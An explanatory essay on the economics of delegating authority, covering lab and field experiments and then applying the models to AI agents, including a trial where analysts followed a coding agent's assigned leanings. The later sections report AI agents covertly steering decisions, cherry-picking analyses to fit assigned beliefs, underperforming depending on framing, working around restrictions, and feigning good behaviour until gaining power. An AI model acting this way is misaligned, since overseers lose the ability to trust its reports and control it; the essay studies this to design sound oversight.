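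The principal first made an irreversible decision to keep the right to choose the card or give it to the agent. Both players then chose how hard to search. An effort of 60, for instance, gave a player a 60% chance of seeing every card. The cost of searching rose with the square of the effort, up to 25 points for a 100% chance. The player without the right to choose could then recommend a card before the other player chose one.

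The study, including its follow-up versions, had 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich. In the main versions, participants played ten rounds with changing partners and earned about 33.50 Swiss francs (35 dollars) for an hour. Measured as gains over the face-up card, congruence (α) was 25/30, or 0.83, when the other player's favourite paid 35, and 10/30, or 0.33, when it paid 20. The theory predicts that all principals delegate at 0.83 and none at 0.33.

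| α (principal) | β (agent) | Predicted to delegate | Delegated | Principal's points if kept | Principal's points if delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.83 | 0% | 16% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0% | 14% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 100% | 36% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 0.83 | 0.33 | 100% | 43% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Principals delegated more when α was higher. But in the last row, those who kept control gave up a lot, since those who delegated earned 45% more. The agents of those who delegated also earned more, 18.1 points against 15.9. The principals chose whether to delegate, so the two groups may differ in other ways. However, in nearly all sessions the agents had to set their effort for both cases before they knew the principal's choice, so the principals who kept control could have had the same hard-working agents by delegating.

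The third row is a weaker test than it looks, because the theory predicts that delegating there would raise the principal's earnings only from 23.3 to 24.0 points, a gain that a principal could reasonably ignore. The actual gap was 5.8 points because the players' efforts differed from the prediction.

### Authority changed effort more than predicted

This table gives the average efforts in the version where α was 0.83 and β was 0.33:

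| | Principal, predicted | Principal, actual | Agent, predicted | Agent, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal keeps the right | 45 | 58 | 35 | 17 |
| Principal delegates | 25 | 21 | 55 | 65 |

Aghion and Tirole's model correctly predicts that delegation makes the agent work harder and the principal work less hard. But the agent's effort rose by 48 points rather than the predicted 20, and it also rose by far more than predicted in the other three versions.

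Part of the reason is that agents who could be overruled chose zero effort in 29% to 50% of cases, depending on the version. This was almost never sensible. In the version above, agents expected the principal to have a 69% chance of seeing the cards, so an effort of 5 would have brought them about 0.46 points on average (0.05 × 0.31 × 30) at a cost of 0.06. The agents who chose zero seem to have understood the game, because they worked at least as hard as others when they had the right to decide.

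Uninformed principals rubber-stamped the agent's recommendation 94% of the time, and informed principals who had kept the right to decide always chose their own favourite option. So the agents were right to expect an informed principal to overrule them, but they overreacted to this risk.

When interests conflicted, with α and β both at 0.33, agents who received the right to decide worked much harder than predicted, but principals who delegated still earned 4 points less than those who kept control.

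### Why principals kept control

Pessimism about the agents explains only a little of why principals kept the right to decide. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they thought the agent would work in each case, then used the answers to calculate what those who kept the right could have expected from delegating. When α was 0.83, these principals' own beliefs favoured delegation in 68% of cases with a high β and 92% with a low one.

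Inexperience explains some of the reluctance to delegate. In a version of the experiment with 50 rounds and a larger predicted gain from delegating, the delegation rate rose during the first half and then levelled off at about 57%. Of the 32 principals, 44% never changed their choice after round 25.

Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, is a poor explanation because delegating was the safer choice. A principal who delegated and then did nothing still had at least 10 points if the agent found no favourite. A principal who kept the right to decide and searched as hard as the average one could finish the round with 1.5 points. Fehr and colleagues also show that realistic loss aversion would have made the players with authority search less than the standard prediction, but they searched more.

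Kindness and resentment don't explain the agents' behaviour either. Agents had nobody to thank or blame when a computer assigned the right to decide by a virtual coin toss, yet they worked about as hard as when the principal had chosen.

The best-supported explanation is that people dislike being overruled. When a principal delegates and the agent picks the option the agent likes best, the principal gets 35 points. Principals who had seen the cards knew they could have had 40, and they were about 20 percentage points less likely to delegate again in the next round than principals who also got 35 points but had not seen the cards.

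Fehr and colleagues also ran a version in which a principal who delegated could neither search nor recommend a card, so could not be overruled. Principals delegated 67% of the time, compared with 41% in a similar version where they could be overruled, even though delegating paid better when they could be overruled. Both groups were small, with 28 and 32 participants. Principals who could not be overruled still kept control a third of the time, so the possibility of being overruled can't fully explain why principals keep control.

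Fehr and colleagues interpret the dislike of being overruled as anticipated regret. They support this by noting that principals who turned down more small gambles in a separate task, such as an even chance of winning 6 francs or losing 4, also delegated less. I find this interpretation less convincing, since people turn down such gambles for several reasons, but the evidence that being overruled matters doesn't depend on it.

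### Putting a price on the right to decide

Someone may also want to make the decision themselves, whatever the result. This is hard to measure because the right to decide usually changes the result too. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found a way to separate the value of deciding from the value of the result.

Principals in the experiment stated the lowest effort from the agent at which they would delegate a decision. At that effort, they should find keeping the decision and delegating it equally attractive. Each option amounts to a lottery with known prizes and probabilities for both players. Later, the experimenters offered the principals the same two lotteries with no decision attached and asked what sure payment would be as good as each one.

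Suppose a principal is indifferent between delegating and keeping control, but values the lottery from delegating at 60 and the lottery from keeping control at 50 when no decision comes with either. The principal must then value the right to decide at 10. Risk aversion can't explain this gap, because it affects a lottery's value in the same way whether or not a decision comes with it.

Most participants valued the right to decide for its own sake. On average, the delegation lottery was worth about 17% more than the control lottery. A board with the same preference would keep a decision that earns it 10 million until delegating promised about 11.7 million. The premium was larger when more money was at stake, so there is no reason to think it disappears in important decisions.

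A premium of 17% would cancel the gain of about 10% that the theory predicts in the last row of the card-game table, but not the 45% that delegating principals actually gained there. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that principals had reasons besides an average taste for control to keep the right to decide.

It is less clear what people enjoy about deciding. Ferreira, in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, reports experiments in France and Japan that compared three motives: power over others, independence from others and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, but of the three motives only self-reliance had a significant effect. If that holds more widely, a manager who won't delegate may prefer to depend on their own work, and reassurance about status won't help much.

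### Advice against delegation

Dessein compares delegating to an agent with asking that agent for advice, when the agent already knows the facts rather than having to find them, as someone did in the card game. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested this choice with 466 participants in Amsterdam, who earned 20 to 26 euros on average for about two hours.

A manager and a worker had to choose project A, B or C, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, A gave the manager 120 points and the worker 10, C gave the manager 10 and the worker 120, and B gave each of them 80. The chance that they wanted the same project was 75%, 60% or 40%, depending on the session. A manager who delegated could first rule out some of the projects.

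Participants tried each arrangement for 20 rounds before managers chose between them. The table shows how much each arrangement earned the manager compared with always picking A, which is the best choice without any information. I calculated the predictions from the paper's formulas. Where the table gives two figures for advice, the theory allows two equilibria.

| Chance that interests agree | Advice, predicted | Advice, actual | Delegation, predicted | Delegation, actual |
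|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 17.5 or 24.1 | 23.0 | 22.5 | 21.2 |
| 60% | 6.0 or 11.3 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0 | −3.5 | 0 | −9.5 |

In the less informative equilibrium, the worker reveals only whether A is best for both. Delegation is then better than advice when interests agree 75% of the time, as in Dessein's result. In the more informative equilibrium, a worker whose interests conflict with the manager's sometimes recommends B and sometimes C, and the manager only sometimes follows a recommendation of C. Advice is then slightly better than delegation.

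Managers didn't choose as Dessein's comparison predicts. They delegated in 37% of cases when interests agreed 75% of the time, 35% at 60% and 29% at 40%, and these differences were not significant. But keeping the decision was usually not a mistake here, because the advice was good. Managers earned significantly more by keeping it than by delegating when interests agreed 60% of the time, and the difference wasn't significant at 75% or 40%.

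Managers who had earned more by delegating in the earlier rounds delegated more often later. How much they said they liked power and control didn't predict whether they delegated, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that managers keep decisions because they like control. It also doesn't directly refute Dessein's model, because the principal in that model knows the agent's bias, while these managers never knew whether a conflict existed in a given round.

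*Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation* (Dominguez Martinez and Sloof, 2016) describes an earlier experiment, from 2012, in which Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim studied two games. In the game where advice was more useful, managers mostly kept the decision. In the other, delegating was clearly better than asking for advice, and managers mostly delegated. A substantial minority still kept the decision in that game, perhaps because they expected workers to be more honest than the workers actually were.

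### Whether workers were too honest

When interests agreed, workers nearly always told the truth, but this was also in their own interest. When interests conflicted, they admitted the conflict or declined to give information in only 2% to 12% of cases. The messages therefore don't support the explanation that advice worked because workers dislike lying.

The experimenters also measured honesty in a separate game, where workers could earn more by overstating a number between 1 and 6. About a third always reported the true number, but these workers lied about conflicts of interest almost as readily as everyone else. Managers who believed everything they were told in that game were only slightly more likely to follow the workers' advice.

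In 2016 Dominguez Martinez and Sloof concluded that neither honest workers nor gullible managers explained the results. The 2026 version of the paper gives gullible managers a small role in the explanation. Suppose C is best for both sides, but the manager is expected to choose B whatever the worker says. The worker would earn 10 points from B and 100 from C. If more than one manager in ten takes messages at face value, the worker can expect more than 10 points from saying "C". A few trusting managers can therefore give all workers a reason to tell the truth when interests agree. There is little direct evidence for this argument.

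Years of accurate reports therefore don't prove that an adviser is honest, because the adviser may never have had a reason to lie. A manager can better judge an adviser's honesty by checking the reports from cases where the two of them wanted different things.

### Managers who delegated set their limits too loosely

When managers did delegate, they ruled out more projects as interests diverged, which is what the theory of limits predicts. On average they allowed 2.6 of the three projects when interests agreed 75% of the time, 1.9 at 60% and 1.7 at 40%.

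Managers should have set tighter limits. With interests agreeing only 40% of the time, the best limit was to allow A alone, which amounts to not delegating. Only 42% of managers' choices allowed a single project, and 13% allowed all three, which is why delegation did so badly in the last row of the table. Managers here delegated too much, whereas people in the card game kept too much control. A principal who had learned only that they tend to keep too much control would delegate even more here and make the mistake worse.

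Limiting workers' choices did little harm to their relationship with the manager. When the manager had ruled out C and both sides turned out to want it, the worker could punish the manager by choosing A, which paid nobody, instead of B, which paid each of them 10. Workers did so in at most 10% of such cases. Workers with a free choice didn't show much gratitude either. When their interests conflicted with the manager's, they chose the project that was worst for the manager at least three-quarters of the time.

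### Two field studies

Students playing for small sums with strangers may behave differently from officials or managers. Two studies of real organisations examined the effects of having more or less discretion at work, and their results seem at first to conflict.

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run with the government of Punjab in Pakistan and about 600 officials who buy supplies for public offices. These officials need approval from government monitors, who can delay a purchase by asking for more paperwork. The researchers randomly gave some officials more autonomy by limiting the documents that monitors could demand and giving the officials more cash to spend directly. Others received performance pay, some received both, and the rest received neither.

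Autonomy alone reduced the prices officials paid by about 9%, with no loss of quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect overall. It worked only where the monitor did not cause such delays, since a reward for buying well is of little use to an official who can't get a purchase approved.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, with green the most promising, but managers could still hire whom they liked. After the firms introduced it, new employees stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. Managers who more often passed over green applicants for yellow ones hired employees who left sooner. If these managers had mainly been using what they learned in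 interviews, their exceptions should have improved the results.

This second study is weaker evidence about cause because managers were not randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions. The researchers compared managers who had similar applicants, but a manager who makes many exceptions may also run a worse workplace. How long people stay is also only one measure of a good hire.

The studies reach different conclusions about discretion because the alternatives to it differed. In Punjab, the alternative to trusting the officials was a monitor who knew less about the purchase and had no reason to hurry. The monitors were also government agents with their own interests. In the hiring study, the alternative was a test that predicted how long people would stay and did not favour particular applicants. A principal who compared an agent's bias with their own typical error would reach the same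 conclusions. The test reduced the firm's error, so the firm had less to gain from the managers' judgement, while the Punjab government had no such substitute for its officials' judgement.

Both studies are therefore evidence against letting someone, such as the monitor in Punjab or a hiring manager in the 15 firms, overrule a better-informed source just because they have the right to. A firm could still allow some exceptions by setting Frankel's minimum average test score.

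### Correcting for a taste for control

The experiments support the models' predictions about who really decides and how authority affects effort, but they contradict the assumption that principals will delegate whenever doing so would benefit them.

A principal can start by writing down the expected result of each arrangement, including how hard the agent would work. In the card game, this alone would have changed most of the decisions to keep control when α was high, because the principals' own estimates already favoured delegating. If the agent still has to find the facts and wants much the same thing as the principal, the estimate of extra effort should probably be higher than the model's, but raising it is risky when their interests conflict.

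If the estimates favour delegating by less than about a sixth and the principal still wants to keep the decision, an ordinary taste for control is enough to explain why. The owner of a small firm may reasonably accept a lower profit in return for making the decisions, but a manager who does this with the shareholders' money, or an official who does it with the public's, is taking a private benefit at someone else's expense.

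A principal can also imagine that the agent already has the right to decide, and ask how much they would pay to take it back. If they would pay nothing, their wish to keep the right probably comes from already having it.

After delegating, the principal should review decisions in batches. In the card game, a single case in which the agent ignored a better option discouraged principals from delegating, even when they were earning more by it. A principal who reviews a year's decisions together can see whether the agent's choices lost more than they gained, and is less likely to take back the right to decide because of one irritating example.

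None of these corrections justifies loosening the limits on what the agent may choose. The managers in Amsterdam lost money by permitting too much when their interests diverged from the agent's, so a principal who delegates should still work out the limits from the agent's bias.

A principal who keeps the decision should watch for agents who have given up. In the card game, some people never made an effort when they could be overruled, while others worked harder than was in their interest. Fehr and colleagues suggest that organisations should try to find out how each person responds to being overruled before filling jobs that carry no authority. One way is to give a person a small decision of their own and see whether their work on it improves.

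## Applying the models to AI workers

An organisation that uses AI agents can lose control of decisions it never meant to delegate. People usually keep formal authority over the large ones. *rTaste* (2026), a paper on AI agents' judgement of research ideas, cites a risk assessment in which the evaluator METR examined agents inside four leading AI laboratories. METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets, although leading laboratories report that agents write much of their code. This finding describes only formal authority, so a principal who is about to change an agent's permissions should first find out who has real authority now.

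### Measuring who decides

Aghion and Tirole's first indicator is how often the superior overrules the subordinate. For a coding agent, this can be measured as the share of its permission requests that the user refuses. According to the newsletter The AI Architect, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests, and in August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking by default. A refusal rate of 7% could mean that the agent almost always proposes something sensible, or that users approve requests without reading them. The newsletter gives the second explanation.

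The count also leaves out proposals the agent never makes. A human manager may drop an idea for fear of the board, whereas an AI's training may make some recommendations almost impossible to get. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) tested models on 20 two-option decisions, adding circumstances that gave a legitimate reason to switch. After the training that aligns it with its vendor's values, Meta's Llama was much less able to change its recommendation. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. A company can try the same test by changing its stated priorities and seeing whether the recommendation ever changes.

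Aghion and Tirole also look at whose favour people seek, but for an AI agent it is easier to look at whose interests its recommendations serve. When Park had models rank the groups affected by a decision, alignment training changed the order of priority instead of making it neutral. Park calls the result "stacked delegation", in which the company delegates to a system whose vendor has already limited what it will recommend.

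A more direct way to measure real authority is to change which option the agent favours and see whether the decision changes too. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two defensible options the agent argues for. A person who ignores the agent will still choose its option half the time. If the agent settles a share r of the decisions and the person settles the rest independently, the person will choose the agent's option in r + (1 − r)/2 of cases. So if the person chooses the agent's option in a share f of cases, the agent's share of real authority is r = 2f − 1.

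### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin toss

*Who's Aligned to Whom*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports a randomised trial of this kind. Fifty analysts trained in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, spent about an hour working with Claude Code. They had to advise a fictional farming cooperative whether to expand or end an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted to see a productivity gain of roughly 3 to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

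The analysts faced five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs
- compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels directly with statistical adjustments
- estimate the effect on enrolled farms, or on the full membership
- count every farm equally, or weight farms by production
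- recommend expanding the service, or ending it

For each participant and each decision, a coin toss set the option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from participants, to make an honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. Each of the first four choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news article, so these choices could easily determine whether the service met the board's target.

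On those four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The formula above therefore gives the agent 72% of the real authority, which matches the first effect in the table.

| What the agent's lean changed | Effect in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Switching away from a position already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |
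| Final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |

The last two effects are not statistically significant at the 0.05 level, but the agent had already influenced the final recommendation through the earlier steps. In an exploratory analysis, the leans it was assigned on the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who approves only the conclusion may therefore be approving something that the agent's earlier choices largely determined.

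Participants' accounts were a poor guide to this influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. People failed to acknowledge influences on their judgment before AI too. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents relied on manipulated listing prices as heavily as students did, but largely denied it.

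This is real authority without formal authority. The agent had no right to decide anything, since the participants could reject any suggestion and the report was theirs to submit. Yet on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper. On 39% of the decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

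In the factory example, the manager knew which site was profitable. Here neither option was correct, and the agent's advantage was that it had an argument ready. Listeners in the models of advice correct for bias, but the participants could not because they did not know there was any.

The agent in the trial had instructions to take a side, so an ordinary agent may have less influence. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. Both options were defensible, so the trial measures who decided but can't show that the decisions got worse.

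Other parts of the work probably got better with AI. Eleven more analysts chose to work without it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, puts the share of analyses with serious flaws at 55% without AI and 6% with it, and the median time at 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The analysts chose their own groups and one group was tiny, but the gap in flaws is large.

Agents also have leanings that nobody assigned. In a check without hidden instructions, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If a hundred firms each hire an analyst who uses this agent, the analysts' reports may agree because of the agent's leanings, and a reader could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

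### Which assumptions carry over

**Congruence.** A board usually has to take its managers' preferences as they are, while a developer can change an AI's by training it. Measuring the result is harder. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposing beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data, partly because they tried several analyses and reported one that suited the belief. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports an experiment where the bias appeared in the agents' written conclusions but not in their estimates, so a reviewer who checked only the numbers would have missed it.

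That experiment also compared how two agents responded to the same biased instructions. Across 193 modelling decisions, the correlation between their shifts was −0.03. A principal who has measured one agent's bias therefore knows little about another's, and should not reuse a congruence estimate when a vendor replaces the model.

Some apparent disagreement arises only because the request is vague. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found signs that the framing of a task affects an agent's analysis less when the user clearly states which quantity to estimate. Stating the quantity is also the simplest way to limit the agent's discretion.

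**Verification.** In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board that investigates successfully can recognise the best project, but an overseer may study an AI's proposal for days and still not know whether it is good. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes work that a principal can check without trusting whoever produced it, such as mathematical proofs and formally verified code, from open-ended research, which needs either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. If the overseer cannot check proposals at all, it can only approve all of them or refuse all of them.

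Automated checking lets a principal examine far more proposals. This could weaken a human agent's initiative, but that is much less of a concern with an AI. However, *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that AI judges can abandon correct verdicts after hearing someone else's opinion, even a hesitant one, so it is safer not to show the checker the agent's own report of success.

**Effort.** An AI has no ordinary cost of effort, so the main argument for delegating to a human manager largely disappears. Take the earlier board with a congruence of 0.8 and a checking cost of E², and replace the manager with an AI that finds a project 70% of the time whoever holds the right to decide:

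| | Board keeps the right | Board delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 0.541 | 0.586 |
| AI with fixed effort | 0.608 | 0.583 |

The result does not depend on these numbers, because delegation can benefit the board only by making the agent work harder. The board can still save effort by checking less, but it gains nothing by giving up the right to overrule. The calculation leaves out the delay while an agent waits for approval, and avoiding that delay can be a good reason to delegate.

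Treating an AI worker's effort as fixed is only an approximation. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that the quality of a model's work varied with how a task was framed.

Overloading a supervisor also loses its advantage with AI agents, because an engineer who has too many checks each one less but none of them works harder as a result. In slides from the Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans suggested that human judgement may get worse as one person monitors more situations. Tomašev and colleagues think organisations need to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error.

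### When the AI changes how hard people work

The effort problem returns if a human works alongside the AI. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) replace the board in Aghion and Tirole's model with an AI. The AI finds the principal's best project with probability E without extra effort, while the human still has to make an effort. The principal gives either the AI or the human the right to decide.

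Athey and colleagues give the example of a driver in a partly automated lorry. The driver may handle unusual roadworks better than the AI, but may also want to drive too fast or make a detour past a friend's town. Like the manager discussed earlier, the driver makes less effort when the AI is better, and even less when the AI has the right to decide. They warn that people may "fall asleep at the wheel".

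As an illustration, let B and b be 1, α be 0.8, β be 0.4 and the human's effort cost be 0.625e²:

| AI's chance of success (E) | Human effort, AI decides | Human effort, human decides | Principal's payoff, AI decides | Principal's payoff, human decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.614 | 0.652 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.660 | 0.692 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.906 | 0.849 |

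The human should have the right to decide until the AI succeeds 70% of the time. Without any AI, the human's effort would be 0.8 and the principal would get 0.64. The principal gets less than that if an AI that succeeds 30% of the time has the right to decide, because the AI's help doesn't make up for the lost human effort.

(These figures come from the paper's payoffs and effort conditions. A shortcut in the working paper, which implies that the AI should always decide when effort costs are quadratic and E is below α, has the ratio of efforts upside down.)

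Athey and colleagues conclude that a principal may prefer a less reliable AI even when a more reliable one is available. It may even choose an AI whose suggestions the human dislikes, so that the human works harder to avoid them. These choices make sense only if a company can't motivate people in some other way. Athey told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does parts of their jobs. It seems better to try that first.

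The model covers one period, so a person who makes little effort today is just as capable tomorrow. This assumption fails if, as some argue, working with agents erodes overseers' skill. Anthropic asks in its institute's research agenda how people will become experts if AI takes over the junior work that used to train them.

Suppose that after some years out of practice, effort costs the human twice as much. When E is 0.7, the human's effort falls from 0.24 to 0.12 if the AI decides and from 0.58 to 0.29 if the human decides. The principal's payoff falls to 0.729 in both cases, so the principal gains nothing by taking the decision back. But when the AI fails, the human now finds a project only 12% of the time, down from 24%. The right to decide, which the principal could easily take back on the first day, may be of little use after five years because nobody is left who can use it well. This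 is mostly an argument about what could happen, and its strength will depend on how much practice people keep.

### How much discretion to give

The best argument for giving AI workers more discretion is that human approval often adds little and can do harm. If reviewers approve almost everything, the approval step delays work without protecting the company much. When reviewers do intervene, they may do so in the wrong cases. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of radiologists. Giving radiologists the tool's predictions did not improve their performance on average, and they frequently overrode it when it was confident, much like the hiring managers who overruled a job test.

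The radiologists followed the AI too little, while the analysts in Anthropic's trial followed their AI agent without much thought. This is probably because radiologists form their own view of a scan, whereas many of the analysts had no view until they saw the agent's. Requiring a human to sign off on decisions would not fix either problem.

One argument against giving AI workers more discretion is that, by the calculation above, an AI's effort gives the principal little reason to give up the right to overrule it. One model may also make the same mistake in thousands of places, whereas a firm's human managers make different ones. People may not notice a poor judgement call when the code runs and the arithmetic is correct. A principal who can't rule out that an AI has hostile aims also has to consider the worst result as well as the average.

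Together these points favour giving agents discretion over work that someone can check afterwards and reverse. They give much less support for letting agents decide what to measure, which problem to solve or when a result is good enough.

### An agent that fixes software faults

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to repair faults in its software. The agent knows the code better than the engineers who would review its work, so if it could only recommend repairs, they would often approve them without properly checking. The shop can sort the agent's decisions by how much it would lose from a mistake and whether anyone could undo it. Tomašev and colleagues similarly distinguish drafting an email, which is reversible, from sending one or deleting a database.

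Suppose an engineer's review costs 25 dollars, 2% of the fixes that pass the automated tests are harmful, and a reviewer catches half of those. If a harmful fix loses L dollars, a review saves 0.02 × 0.5 × L on average, so it is worth 25 dollars only when L is above 2,500. This gives the first version of the grant:

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reproducing a fault, or drafting and testing a fix in a separate copy | Agent decides |
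| Releasing a reversible fix that could lose up to 2,500 dollars | Agent decides, up to ten a day |
| Releasing a fix that could lose more, such as one to the payment system | Engineer approves |
| Deleting customer data, changing the tests, or changing the agent's own permissions | Engineer approves after seeing evidence the agent did not produce |

The daily cap protects the shop if the 2% estimate is badly wrong. If the shop needs two days to notice harmful fixes and can afford to lose 50,000 dollars, it can allow 20 unreviewed fixes in that time, or ten a day. As Fudenberg and Liang's work implies, the cap limits the possible gain as well as the harm, so the shop should also withhold data that the agent doesn't need, such as customer records. If the agent hands tasks to other agents, any fixes they release should count towards the same limit of ten a day.

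Some faults can reasonably be fixed in two ways, such as a quick patch or a slower rewrite. An engineer who sees only the finished patch is in the same position as the analysts in the trial. KIberblick suggests that engineers write down their own preference before asking the agent, and ask it for the best argument for the other option. Turner would use the agent's configuration file to tell it to point out such choices and explain why a competent person might decide differently.

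A run of 300 unreviewed fixes with no harmful ones would be one reason to give the agent more authority. This would take 30 days at the cap of ten a day, and it would suggest that the true rate of harmful fixes is probably below 1%. (At a rate of 1%, such a run would happen only about 5% of the time.) Reviews would then be worthwhile only for fixes that could do more than 5,000 dollars of damage, and the shop could raise the limit to that amount. To keep the worst loss at 50,000 dollars, it would also have to lower the cap to five a day or learn to notice harmful fixes within one day.

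The shop should also test its reviewers by slipping known faults into the proposals they see. If they catch one in ten instead of half, a review is worth its cost only when the possible loss exceeds 12,500 dollars. A fix that could lose 12,000 dollars falls below that threshold but still has an expected loss of 240 dollars. If the repair is worth only 100 dollars, the shop should reject it or demand better evidence rather than release it without review.

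The shop can find out who settles the judgement calls by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. It would first tell the engineers that it will sometimes choose at random which repair the agent favors, then do so in 100 choices between defensible repairs. If the engineers choose the agent's side 55 times, they are mostly deciding for themselves. If they choose it 86 times, the shop has in effect delegated these decisions to the agent, and should either set limits on what it delegates or give engineers time to form a view before they see the agent's.

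The shop should narrow the agent's authority if harmful fixes become more common, if the agent splits large changes into pieces that fall under the limit, or if its logs show it working around a restriction. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes one way to search such logs. The researchers wrote a precise definition of each kind of misbehaviour, tested it on 100 random runs, and had a second model argue against every case flagged as severe. People then reviewed the disagreements.

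A new model from the vendor should start again with the first version of the grant of authority, because the old model's record is little evidence of how the new one will behave. Even a long clean record on small fixes does not justify letting an agent delete customer data unsupervised, since an agent with hostile aims would have good reason to behave well until it had that power.
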